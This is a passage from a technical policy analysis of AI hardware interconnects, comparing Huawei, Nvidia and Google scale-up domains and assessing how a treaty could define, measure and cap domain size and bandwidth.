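|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 / Atlas 900 A3 | 384 chips | 384 chips | More than 1,000 deployed |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips (September 2025) | 1,024 chips (July 2026) | In commercial use, number not given |
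| Atlas 960 | 15,488 chips (September 2025) | 4,096 chips, as the Atlas 960E (September 2026) | Under testing |

Xu described the full Atlas 950 as 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Early in 2026, Huawei was still advertising up to 8,192 chips in a press release for a trade show in Barcelona (AAP, *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing*). Huawei first exhibited the machine in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai (Li, 2026, *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*), in a version with 1,024 chips. In September, the state news agency Xinhua gave 1,024 as the maximum for the whole generation (Dong and Bai, 2026, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*).

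The smaller number fits the machine's design. According to Epoch AI, Huawei could not build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips, so it chose a hierarchy called UB-Mesh. Sixty-four chips share a rack, 16 racks make a pod of 1,024, and a further layer of switches joins eight pods. The exhibited machine is therefore the size of one pod. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while traffic between distant chips shares links and may be slowed by congestion. Xu's figure of 2 TB/s per chip is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the network, and two distant chips may exchange data with each other more slowly.

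*UB-Mesh* (2025) describes a network that also relies mainly on copper. Its chips connect directly to one another wherever possible, with fewer switches in between. Connecting every pair among 8,192 chips would take more than 33 million cables, so the design connects all members of small groups to one another and then links the groups. Short copper cables make up an estimated 86.7% of the total, partly because they are more reliable than optical modules. Xu's description of the Atlas 950 as "all-optical" referred to the links between cabinets.

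The Atlas 960E combines the two technologies. Its optics are near-packaged, meaning that the component that converts electrical signals into light sits a few centimetres from the chip, rather than in a plug-in module as in CloudMatrix. The shorter electrical path wastes less power and supports higher data rates. Co-packaged optics puts the converter inside the chip's package, which shortens the path further but makes a failed converter harder to replace.

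Huawei's announcement, published by newswit as *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), describes a system that combines short copper links with longer optical ones. The 960E uses 5,500 near-packaged units of 7.2 Tb/s each in place of 48,000 ordinary 800 Gb/s modules. Huawei claims that this saves more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per chip, and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the number of replaced modules as 40,000, but 48,000 modules would have a total capacity of 38,400 Tb/s, which is closer to the new units' 39,600 Tb/s.

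Stronger chips partly explain the reduction in size. With 4,096 chips, the 960E delivers 8,000 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers, the same as Xu had promised from the 8,192-chip Atlas 950, but only about a quarter of what he announced for the 15,488-chip Atlas 960. Huawei has brought forward the first version of the Ascend 960 chip by three quarters of a year, to early 2027. It is unclear whether a supernode of the original size will follow.

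Reports also differ on which machines have reached customers. Dong and Bai write that the Ascend series as a whole has more than 1,000 supernodes in commercial use. But according to Yang, Wang said in the keynote that more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C were in place, and mentioned the 950 separately. TechNode reports the same, so the figure most likely refers to CloudMatrix-generation machines. Xu had counted more than 300 supernodes a year earlier.

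If all 1,000 supernodes had the full 384 chips, they would contain 384,000 chips in total, which is plausible because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 alone. The only Huawei domain with a published deployment figure has about five times as many chips as Nvidia's, whereas the Atlas 950 announcement would suggest a hundred times as many.

### Nvidia's next racks

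Nvidia is making its links faster before it makes its domains much larger. Its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps 72 GPUs and copper cables but doubles each GPU's link bandwidth. Epoch AI lists it for the second half of 2026. For the following generation, Rubin Ultra, Nvidia plans a denser rack called Kyber with 144 GPUs and a domain of 576 GPUs across several racks.

| Nvidia system | GPUs per domain | One-way bandwidth per GPU | Links | Expected date |
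|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Copper | Shipping |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Copper | Second half of 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (Kyber) | 144 | 1.8 TB/s | Copper | Disputed, possibly 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | Copper within racks, optics between them | 2028 |

The dates for Rubin Ultra are disputed. In 2025 Xu expected a 576-GPU Nvidia system in 2027. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that the denser racks had slipped to 2028, and Nvidia denied it. Epoch AI mentions the reported delay and puts the 576-GPU domain in 2028. It says Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra, could reach 1,152 GPUs in eight racks of 144.

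Nvidia's rack names can mislead because the company has changed what it counts as a GPU. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, that work as one chip. When Xu compared the Atlas 950 with an "NVL144" due in late 2026, he meant the rack now called Vera Rubin NVL72. The 144 in the old name was the number of dies. His ratio of 56.8 chips to one works only if each die counts as a GPU, while his bandwidth ratio fits the 260 TB/s that Epoch AI gives for the 72-GPU rack. The later NVL144, which uses the Kyber rack, has 144 complete packages.

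Huawei's 910C also contains two dies, and Huawei's engineers treat each die as a separate unit when they assign experts to hardware. A treaty that limited domains to 100 "processors" would therefore have to define the word as either a package or a die. The current Nvidia rack has 144 dies, so it would exceed the limit if dies were counted.

Nvidia's and Huawei's physical designs are converging. Nvidia plans to add optical links once its domains outgrow one rack, and Huawei has increased its use of copper over short distances. The two companies' systems still differ in domain size and chip performance. Epoch AI expects the gap in peak performance per chip to widen from about sevenfold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027.

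### Training on Huawei supernodes

The public evidence that these machines work at scale comes mainly from inference. In Huawei's tests, 160 chips of a CloudMatrix system shared the experts of DeepSeek-R1, with one expert on each die. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 per Nvidia H800, under different operating conditions. The test shows that the domain can handle expert traffic among far more chips than Nvidia's rack contains. Training, however, adds gradients and optimiser data and has to run for weeks without serious interruption.

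In the best-known attempt to train a leading model on Ascend chips, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for R2, even with help from Huawei engineers, and returned to Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI cites the episode as evidence of how immature Huawei's software was, but it does not establish that the supernode's network was at fault.

Huawei has since reported progress but given few details. Wang said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend chips. In the published accounts of the conference, neither he nor Xu named a frontier model trained on a supernode. Xu told journalists that supernodes with the 950DT, the training version of the chip, were still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin around the end of the year. He called the training results "pretty good" and expected many developers to use the machines from 2027, according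 to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a copy of Huawei's summary of the session. The 950 supernodes already in commercial use may therefore be inference machines.

About 70 CloudMatrix systems could perform the estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP of GPT-5's training in three months if they sustained 40% of their peak speed. At 20%, which may be more realistic with immature software, the same run would need about 140 systems. Huawei has deployed many more than that, so raw computing power is not the obstacle. But by Xu's 2025 count, the systems were spread over more than 20 customers, and a single run would need a large number of them in one cluster.

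Huawei says it is deploying and testing a cluster on that scale, an Atlas 950 system with 256,000 chips. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip design arm HiSilicon, told journalists that clusters of this size are meant for training. He expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models with 10 to 40 trillion weights over the next two years. Chip supply may limit how soon they can start. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, so one such cluster would use four-fifths of the year's output.

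## Where the fast domain ends and the cluster network begins

A cap on scale-up domains requires a boundary that inspectors can find. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the chips share one layer of switches and one protocol, and all the signs of a boundary coincide at the rack's edge, where bandwidth drops sharply. In other machines, these signs don't all coincide. Huawei's CloudMatrix spreads one domain over 16 racks and two levels of switches. Google's domains contain thousands of chips, and their size can change from one job to the next.

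### Google's TPU pods

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Up to 9,600 of its eighth-generation training chips, the TPU 8t, form a single scale-up domain, or superpod, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). That is 25 times as many chips as CloudMatrix has. *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, ServeTheHome's account of Google's conference talk, reports that the superpod fills 300 racks, which works out at 32 chips per rack. Customers already use the previous generation, Ironwood, whose domains are almost as large (9,216 chips).

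The chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which every line of chips closes into a ring. Each chip has direct links to six neighbours. Data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between, and each link it crosses is a hop. The farthest chip is halfway round the ring in each dimension, so in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. If the full superpod is a grid of 20 × 20 × 24, the longest route takes 32 hops.

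This layout suits a ring all-reduce better than expert parallelism, in which any chip may need to reach any other. Google therefore gave its inference chip, the TPU 8i, a different network called Boardfly, in which any chip can reach any other in at most seven hops. Four chips share a board, eight boards make a group, and 36 groups make a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active.

Each TPU 8t has 19.2 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth and 400 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. The first figure probably counts both directions, as Google Cloud does in its documentation for older TPUs. If so, each chip can send 1,200 GB/s over its scale-up links, which is 24 times what it can send over its scale-out link and a third more than a Blackwell chip's 900 GB/s. But the TPU divides that bandwidth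 among six neighbours, about 200 GB/s each, while a Blackwell chip can send its full bandwidth to any other chip in the rack.

Beyond the superpod, the chips communicate over a scale-out network called Virgo. It has two layers of switches and can connect more than 134,000 TPUs.

### Domains that software can redraw

Some of the links in a superpod run through optical circuit switches. These steer light from one fibre into another, typically with tiny mirrors, and hold that connection until the settings change. They don't read the address on each packet of data, as an ordinary switch does to decide where to send it. Changing the settings connects the chips at the edge of one block to new neighbours in another block, so operators can split a superpod into separate domains, or rejoin them, without moving a cable. ServeTheHome reports that these domains can have any size or shape.

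The same mechanism lets training continue after hardware fails. The system replaces the failed chip with a spare, reloads the model's last saved state and resumes. According to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, the TPU 8t reconfigures its hardware around failures without human intervention.

This means that a domain's size in use may differ from its size during an inspection. If a treaty capped domains at 1,000 chips, an operator could show inspectors a superpod divided into ten domains of 960 chips, then join them into one domain of 9,600 after the inspectors left. A record of changed settings would not prove cheating, because the settings also change whenever a chip fails.

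The simplest remedy would be to count every chip that the installed fibres and switches could join, whatever the current switch settings. A superpod would then count as 9,600 chips even while cloud customers were renting it in slices of a few dozen. Inspectors could instead have the operator remove the fibres between permitted blocks, but then a spare in one block could not replace a failed chip in another. A third option is a continuous, tamper-proof log of the settings, which would preserve that flexibility but require inspectors to trust the software that controls the switches.

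### Six possible tests

Even specialists use the word "domain" loosely. ServeTheHome applies it to both the 9,600 chips in a superpod and the 134,000 on Virgo. The table shows how many chips in each of three machines would count as one domain under five possible tests.

| Test | Nvidia NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Google TPU 8t superpod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own figure, for comparison | 72 | 384 | 9,600 |
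| Direct memory access of any kind | Whole cluster | Whole cluster | Whole cluster |
| At least 500 GB/s per chip, one-way | 72 | None | 9,600 |
| At most one packet switch on any route | 72 | 8 | 9,600 |
| Chips linked by NVLink | 72 | None | None |
| Same rack | 72 | 32 | 32 |

Engineers usually define a scale-up domain by direct memory access, but most scale-out networks also offer a form of it. In remote direct memory access (RDMA), a network adapter copies data between the memories of two machines without involving their main processors. The TPU 8t can do this over its scale-out network. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a network that used RDMA over Ethernet, so if RDMA counted as direct access, all 16,000 chips would form one domain. A stricter definition could require that a chip reach another's memory with ordinary load and store instructions. However, Google's scale-up links relied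 on RDMA in at least one earlier generation, so a TPU pod might not qualify as a domain under that definition.

The table omits latency because it varies with message size, traffic and distance. Ultra Ethernet, a standard for scale-out networks, aims for round trips of 1 to 20 microseconds, according to SemiAnalysis. If each hop in a superpod took 0.2 microseconds (an illustrative figure), a round trip between the two most distant chips would take about 13 microseconds. A latency limit that excluded Ultra Ethernet would then also split the superpod. An owner could also raise the measured latency by adding a short delay in software before an inspection.

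A bandwidth threshold is hard to set. A threshold of 500 GB/s one-way misses CloudMatrix, whose chips have 350 to 400 GB/s, and Google's TPU v6e, which has 400. Including the older TPU v5e would require lowering the threshold to 200 GB/s. But that is also the speed of a 1.6 Tb/s Ethernet port, and the network equipment maker Arista has already announced 1.6 Tb/s switches. A cluster with one such port per chip would count as a single domain.

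Arista lists a single-hop network among the common characteristics of scale-up. Only the eight chips within a CloudMatrix server would count as a domain under that test, because data travelling between two servers passes through three switch chips. For a torus, the result depends on what counts as a hop. No packet switch lies between any two TPUs in a superpod, but the data may pass through dozens of other chips. The test can also be too broad, because a few servers plugged into one ordinary Ethernet switch are a single hop apart.

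A test based on one vendor's protocol would be easy to apply but would cover only that vendor's customers. A test based on NVLink, for example, would leave out Huawei and Google. A list of protocols would need an update whenever a company introduced or renamed one.

Racks are the easiest thing for an inspector to count, but an inspector learns the least about the network from them. A limit of 72 chips per rack would permit a superpod of 9,600 chips, because each of its racks holds only 32. It would also count a rack of four older eight-chip servers as one domain, although the servers are connected only by the scale-out network.

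A better rule might put the boundary where bandwidth per chip drops sharply. The drop is about ninefold at the edge of Nvidia's rack, sevenfold at the edge of CloudMatrix and probably 24-fold at the edge of a superpod, so the rule would match the domain size the maker states in all three cases. An operator could not evade the rule by speeding up the slower network, because that would make the domain larger. The rule would work less well for Huawei's Atlas 950, which groups chips at three levels of 64, 1,024 and 8,192. If bandwidth falls a little at each level, inspectors and owners could reasonably disagree about which drop marks the boundary.

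### The same technology on both sides of the boundary

Scale-out networks have long used Ethernet, while scale-up networks have mostly used proprietary links. Several companies now want to use Ethernet for both. In 2025 the switch-chip maker Broadcom published a specification called Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), which it planned to standardise through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data centre hardware (APNIC, 2025). That October, Broadcom, Nvidia and 10 other companies launched a joint effort there called Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN). The first version of the ESUN standard came out in February 2026, by which time more than 175 companies were taking part, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics*.

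ESUN reduces Ethernet's packet overhead by assuming a fixed set of connected chips. On a scale-out network, which is large and changing, each packet carries 28 to 48 bytes of addressing so that switches can route it. Keysight's *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026) explains that ESUN replaces this with a four-byte header. For a 256-byte message, that cuts the overhead from as much as 19% to under 2%. Operators enter every chip's address in the switches' tables in advance, and the switches discard anything sent to an unknown address. Software can therefore change the boundaries of an ESUN domain too, by editing the tables to control which chips can communicate.

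The ESUN specification also estimates that cutting link bandwidth by 20% in a domain of 128 chips makes training 5% slower.

In August 2026 Keysight, which sells network test equipment, wrote that no commercial switch or adapter implemented ESUN yet. Cooney (2026) reported in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* that by October Arista was offering designs for complete racks, with ESUN inside the racks and another version of Ethernet between them. ESUN can run on standard Ethernet switch chips, so an inspector may not be able to tell from a switch's hardware whether it belongs to the fast domain or the cluster network.

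UALink, a rival open standard, began further from Ethernet. Like NVLink, it lets chips load from and store to each other's memory. Its first specification, from April 2025, allows a single tier of switches to connect up to 1,024 chips (UALink consortium, 2025). The consortium's chairman, Kurtis Bowman, expected a full range of chips and switches around 2027 (Converge Digest, *Kurtis Bowman, Chairman, UALink Consortium*).

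That timetable now looks doubtful. *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 4 December 2026) reported that the chip maker Marvell would concentrate on Ethernet-based products, including UALink over Ethernet, instead of native UALink switches. Shilov had reported in June that the first racks of AMD's Helios system also run UALink over Ethernet. This combination is not a UALink consortium standard, according to INTERNET Watch's *Scale-up Network（6）「UALoE」とは何か？* (2026). A treaty that listed protocols by name would have to specify whether such a rack used UALink or Ethernet.

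Nvidia has kept NVLink proprietary but opened it to other companies' chips through its NVLink Fusion programme. Amazon intends to support it from its Trainium4 chip onward. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is adopting it for custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*. In November 2026 the South Korean company Rebellions announced plans to use it for its R200 chips. As these systems arrive, inspectors who find NVLink can no longer assume the chips are Nvidia's.

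Huawei has gone furthest in using one protocol both within and between supernodes. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei published the specification of UnifiedBus 2.0 in 2025 and designed it to connect more than 10,000 chips in a supernode and eventually a million in a cluster. At its 2026 conference, Huawei said that customers could join several Ascend 960 supernodes with either UnifiedBus or RDMA over Ethernet (Yang Liang, 2026, *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*). Two layers of switches can connect up to 512,000 chips, and changing the layout further raises the limit to a million.

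If a treaty defined a domain as all chips linked by one protocol, a UnifiedBus cluster could count as a single domain of a million chips. The owner could reduce that to 4,096, the maximum for one Ascend 960 supernode, by linking the supernodes with Ethernet instead. Huawei gives the same limit for the supernode's shared memory addresses, so 4,096 is probably closer to what engineers would consider the real boundary.

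### Whether the distinction will last

Broadcom, Huawei and Nvidia each argue for a network design that matches what they sell. Ram Velaga of Broadcom argued in a speech reported by Converge Digest that Ethernet can serve links within a rack, across a cluster and between data centres. Huawei says it similarly aims to connect every component of a cluster on equal terms through a single protocol. Nvidia defends a specialised scale-up network, and claims in *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* that transfers over NVLink have a third of the latency of alternatives built on off-the-shelf Ethernet.

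Dave Lazovsky, who heads Marvell's data centre networking business, also saw a technical reason to keep the layers different. In a 2026 interview published by Wallstreetcn, he said UALink-style direct memory access was inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets. Marvell's later decision to drop native UALink switches suggests that efficiency alone may not decide the outcome. Keysight considers using Ethernet throughout the cluster architecturally sound, but regards its latency, reliability and operational maturity as unproven. Bowman expects today's competing approaches to coexist for a while before customers settle on the most effective one. That would leave fewer scale-up standards, but scale-up and scale-out could still remain separate.

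The speed gap will probably outlast the difference in protocol. Google doubled scale-up bandwidth in its latest generation and raised scale-out bandwidth up to fourfold. The ratio may therefore have halved, but it is still about 24 to one. Closing the gap would be expensive. Giving every chip in a 100,000-chip cluster 900 GB/s to any other, instead of 100 GB/s, would take about nine times as much switch capacity and many more optical modules. Huawei already uses 14 optical modules per chip to provide less than half of that 900 GB/s among only 384 chips.

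## Three ways to measure interconnect

Negotiators could base an interconnect cap on at least three measures. Per-chip link bandwidth, b, is the amount of data one chip can send per second. Aggregate domain bandwidth is N × b, where N is the number of chips in the domain. Bisection bandwidth also depends on how the chips are wired. It is the total capacity of the links between two halves of the chips, for the split that gives the lowest total. Figures below count one direction only, unless stated otherwise.

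### Deriving the bisection

In a non-blocking switched network, such as Nvidia's rack, every chip can send at its full bandwidth, b, wherever its data is going. If the network has N chips and each chip in one half sends to a partner in the other half, N/2 chips send b each, so the bisection bandwidth is N × b / 2 for every split into equal halves.

In a torus like Google's, the bandwidth between two halves of the chips depends on where they are split. In a grid of X × Y × Z chips whose longest side is Z, the split with the least bandwidth cuts across Z. X × Y rings run in that direction, and each must be cut in two places to divide it, so the split severs 2XY links. Each of a chip's six links carries b/6, so the bisection bandwidth is XY × b/3, or N × b / 3Z. This is smaller than the switched result by a factor of 3Z/2.

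A full pod of Google's TPU v5p is a 16 × 20 × 28 grid of chips with 100 GB/s links, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Each of the 8,960 chips can send 600 GB/s, for an aggregate of 5,376 TB/s. But dividing the pod into halves can cut as few as 640 links, so its bisection bandwidth is only 64 TB/s. A switched network with the same aggregate bandwidth would have a bisection bandwidth of 2,688 TB/s, 42 times as much.

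Two tori with the same chips and links can also differ in bisection. A cube of 8 × 8 × 8 chips has 128 links across its weakest even split, while the same 512 chips arranged as 4 × 4 × 32 have only 32. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) explains that users might choose the long shape for pipeline parallelism and the cube for traffic that needs a high bisection. The optical switches, which change connections in milliseconds, can also "twist" the torus by connecting the edges of its blocks in a different pattern. On a 4 × 4 × 8 slice, this let all chips exchange data with one another 63% faster with no added hardware.

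### The same machines in different units

The table applies these formulas to four machines. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of 350 GB/s for Huawei's chip and takes Ironwood's specifications from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Ironwood's bisection assumes a 16 × 24 × 24 grid, the most compact shape its 64-chip blocks allow. The last row divides per-chip bandwidth by dense 16-bit computing speed.

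| | Nvidia NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Google TPU v5p pod | Google Ironwood pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Per-chip link bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 350 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Aggregate domain bandwidth | 64.8 TB/s | 134 TB/s | 5,376 TB/s | 5,530 TB/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | 32.4 TB/s | 67 TB/s | 64 TB/s | 77 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per TFLOPS | 0.36 GB/s | 0.45 GB/s | 1.31 GB/s | 0.26 GB/s |

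Nvidia's rack has the highest per-chip bandwidth of the four systems but the lowest aggregate and bisection bandwidth. Huawei's machine has the slowest links but twice the aggregate and bisection bandwidth of Nvidia's. A cap on per-chip bandwidth would therefore reach Nvidia's rack before Huawei's machine, while a cap on either of the other two measures would reach Huawei's first. Google's pods have about 40 times Huawei's aggregate bandwidth but roughly the same bisection bandwidth.

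### Per-chip bandwidth and the all-reduce

The time an all-reduce takes is about twice the data each chip holds divided by the per-chip bandwidth, b, however many chips take part. *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the same rule for TPUs. An all-reduce of 1 GB per chip should take 2.2 milliseconds on Nvidia's rack, 3.3 on an Ironwood pod and 5.7 on CloudMatrix. The rule fails for small amounts of data because each hop takes about a microsecond even if it carries almost nothing.

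Tensor parallelism relies on the all-reduce, so a cap on b would slow it directly. A designer could recover some of the speed by having the switches do the adding. Nvidia reported that its eight-chip H100 server had 1.5 times the bisection bandwidth of the A100 version but three times the effective all-reduce bandwidth, partly because the switches did the adding. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), which summarises another chapter of the same textbook, puts the gain in practice lower, at about 30%. With that gain, b could fall by almost a quarter without slowing the all-reduce.

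A designer could also use more chips with slower links, as Huawei does. Each chip then has less computing to do and can exchange data more slowly, but the designer has to divide the work more finely.

### Aggregate, bisection and expert traffic

Suppose a batch in expert parallelism produces 1 TB of activations, spread evenly over the domain, and each chip sends an equal share of its activations to every other chip. On a non-blocking network, the chips' own links limit the speed, so the exchange takes 1 TB divided by the aggregate bandwidth. That is 15 milliseconds on Nvidia's rack and 7.4 on Huawei's machine.

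For Ironwood the same calculation gives 0.18 milliseconds, which is far too low. Half the data has to cross the weakest split, a quarter of a terabyte in each direction, which takes 3.3 milliseconds at 77 TB/s. The pod therefore finishes only a little more than twice as fast as CloudMatrix, despite its very large aggregate bandwidth. Aggregate bandwidth predicts how long expert traffic takes on switched machines, but for a torus the prediction has to use bisection bandwidth. Using bisection would add nothing to a treaty that covered only non-blocking machines, because their bisection bandwidth is always half their aggregate.

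Owners could lower a domain's aggregate bandwidth by splitting it. If Huawei's 384 chips formed twelve domains of 32, each would have 11.2 TB/s, a twelfth of the original figure. This would slow training only slightly, since enlarging domains beyond 32 chips brought little benefit in the modelled runs of DeepSeek-V3.

Bisection is even easier to reduce, because developers seldom need all the chips to exchange data evenly. They can keep each expert group inside a compact block and use the links between blocks for gradients. A non-blocking network is best for uniform traffic, but language-model training follows regular patterns that leave it with excess capacity in some directions, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). A designer could remove that excess and report a much lower bisection without changing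 the speed of an all-reduce.

A scale-up network can also have a lower bisection than the slower network outside it. If Google's newest superpod, the TPU 8t, is a grid of 20 × 20 × 24 chips with 200 GB/s per link, its bisection is 160 TB/s. The same 9,600 chips can each send 50 GB/s over the Virgo scale-out network, which Gupta and Mugazambi describe as non-blocking. Their bisection over Virgo would therefore be up to 240 TB/s, although each chip's combined scale-up links are 24 times faster than its Virgo connection. A bisection limit meant for scale-up domains could permit the superpod and prohibit the ordinary cluster network.

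### Bandwidth per unit of compute

A fourth option is to divide b by the chip's computing speed, C, which indicates how often the chip has to wait for data. A Blackwell chip can send one byte for every 2,800 operations, compared with one per 2,200 for Huawei's chip and one per 3,800 for Ironwood. If a training layout needs to send more bytes per operation than the chip can, communication takes longer than computation and the chip sits idle. The links on Huawei's chip are slow in absolute terms but fast relative to its computing speed.

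This unit is awkward as a cap because a designer can comply by making the chip more powerful. Ironwood has the same link bandwidth as the v5p and five times the computing speed, so its ratio is a fifth as high. A ceiling of 0.3 GB/s per TFLOPS would allow Ironwood but ban the much weaker v5p and Nvidia's and Huawei's machines. Ironwood would wait more often than the v5p in some layouts, but it would still usually train a model sooner.

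The ratio also depends on how compute is measured, which is disputed. At the 720 PFLOPS that Nvidia lists for its rack with sparse 8-bit numbers, the ratio falls to 0.09 GB/s per TFLOPS. With dense 16-bit numbers and two-way bandwidth, it is 0.72 for the same rack.

### Counting choices

The next table shows how common counting choices change each figure.

| Choice | Per-chip | Aggregate | Bisection | Per TFLOPS |
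|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count both directions | Doubles | Doubles | Doubles | Doubles |
| Count each of two dies as a chip | Halves | No change | No change | No change |
| Include unused ports on the chips | Rises | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Use switches with 2:1 oversubscription | No change | No change | Halves | No change |
| Rate compute with sparsity | No change | No change | No change | Halves |

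**Direction.** The confusion between one-way and two-way bandwidth also affects bisection figures. Nvidia's figure for its eight-chip H100 server is 3.6 TB/s. Each chip sends 450 GB/s one-way, so four chips can send 1.8 TB/s to the other four, and Nvidia must have counted both directions. Google quotes 47 petabits per second (Pb/s) of bisection bandwidth for Virgo's 134,000 chips. At 400 Gb/s each, half of those chips could send at most 26.8 Pb/s to the other half, so Google probably counted both directions too.

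Bandwidth figures can also be misread when their units and scope are unclear. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes a network "operating at 9.6 Tb/s" that links 9,216 chips. This is the bandwidth of one chip, in bits and counting both directions, though a reader might take it for the whole pod's.

**Chips or dies.** Ironwood, Blackwell and Huawei's 910C all have two dies per chip. Measuring bandwidth per die would halve Nvidia's per-chip figure to 450 GB/s and Huawei's to 175 GB/s, with no change in the hardware. A per-die measure would also have to exclude the connection between the two dies. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this connection carries up to 540 GB/s in total in the 910C, so including it could make the per-die figure higher than the per-chip one.

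**Ports and modules.** Adding up the parts of a network can greatly overstate its bandwidth. Tom's Hardware multiplied CloudMatrix's 6,912 optical modules by 800 Gb/s and got more than 5.5 Pb/s, or about 690 TB/s, which is five times the aggregate in the table. Using the correct module speed, counting each link once and leaving out the scale-out modules brings the total down to 134 TB/s.

Each optical switch in Google's TPU v4 machine has 136 ports, eight of which are spares for testing and repairs. Inspectors would have to decide whether to count the spares, since an owner could connect them later. CloudMatrix attaches 192 general-purpose processors to the same network as its AI chips. Counting their links would raise aggregate bandwidth but not bisection bandwidth, because the connections between servers have only enough capacity for the AI chips.

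**Oversubscription.** A switch is oversubscribed when the chips below it can send more data than its links to the next level can carry. Nvidia's unreleased 256-chip H100 system was oversubscribed 2:1, and Nvidia gave its all-to-all bandwidth as 57.6 TB/s. For a later system with 256 Grace Hopper chips, Nvidia gave 115.2 TB/s. With two-way links of 900 GB/s, the bisection formula gives 115.2 TB/s for 256 chips, and halving that for oversubscription gives 57.6 TB/s. A cap on per-chip or aggregate bandwidth would apply equally to both systems.

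### Installed capacity and traffic actually carried

All four units describe installed capacity, the most a network could carry if every link ran at full speed. Training never uses all of it. In tests on Google's TPU v5e, an all-gather (the half of an all-reduce in which chips collect finished results) reached about 95% of the rated link speed. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, an all-reduce on an H100 server reaches about 370 of the rated 450 GB/s, but closer to 150 with messages of typical size.

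Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei, measured transfers inside a CloudMatrix machine. They recorded 170 GB/s between two processors in the same server and 150 GB/s between servers, compared with a nominal bandwidth they give as nearly 400 GB/s. The fair comparison is probably with about 200 GB/s, because their software treats each die as a separate processor and a die has only half the chip's links. Bandwidth was 12% lower between servers than within one, whereas Huawei had reported a drop of less than 3% in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*.

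Hu and colleagues then raised the carried traffic without changing the hardware, so counting cables would not have revealed the improvement. Ordinary communication software copies data into a separate buffer before sending it, and half of a die's vector cores may be busy moving data. Their version sends data directly from the memory where it is already stored and uses a dedicated copying engine for large transfers. It increased bandwidth in collective operations such as all-reduce by up to 1.6 times, and language-model training ran up to 1.4 times faster.

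A cap on installed capacity is therefore easier to check, but its effect on training changes as software improves. A cap on carried traffic avoids this problem but needs meters on the links and a specified averaging period. On a 400 Gb/s port, a chip training Llama 3.1 405B would send gradients at 50 GB/s for a quarter of a second and then nothing until the next step. Averaged over the 6.2-second step, this is about 2 GB/s. A limit of 10 GB/s would interrupt the exchange if the meter averaged over a tenth of a second, but would have no effect if it averaged over a minute.

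## Whether a cap falls harder on the side with weaker chips

A state with weaker chips can still build a powerful scale-up domain by putting more chips in it. Huawei's CloudMatrix, for example, uses 384 chips to outperform Nvidia's 72-chip system. A limit on chips per domain would rule out this approach and leave the state with less computing power per domain than its rival.

### What each cap leaves

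The table applies four caps to 2025 machines. The first three match Nvidia's rack, and the fourth lies between the two chips' link speeds. Computing power figures are for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| Cap | Nvidia NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 chips, 180 PFLOPS | 384 chips, 300 PFLOPS | 1.67× |
| 72 chips per domain | 72 chips, 180 PFLOPS | 72 chips, 56 PFLOPS | 0.31× |
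| 64.8 TB/s aggregate bandwidth | 72 chips, 180 PFLOPS | 185 chips, 145 PFLOPS | 0.80× |
| 180 PFLOPS per domain | 72 chips, 180 PFLOPS | 230 chips, 180 PFLOPS | 1.00× |
| 500 GB/s per chip, one-way | 72 chips, 180 PFLOPS, links 44% slower | 384 chips, 300 PFLOPS | 1.67× |

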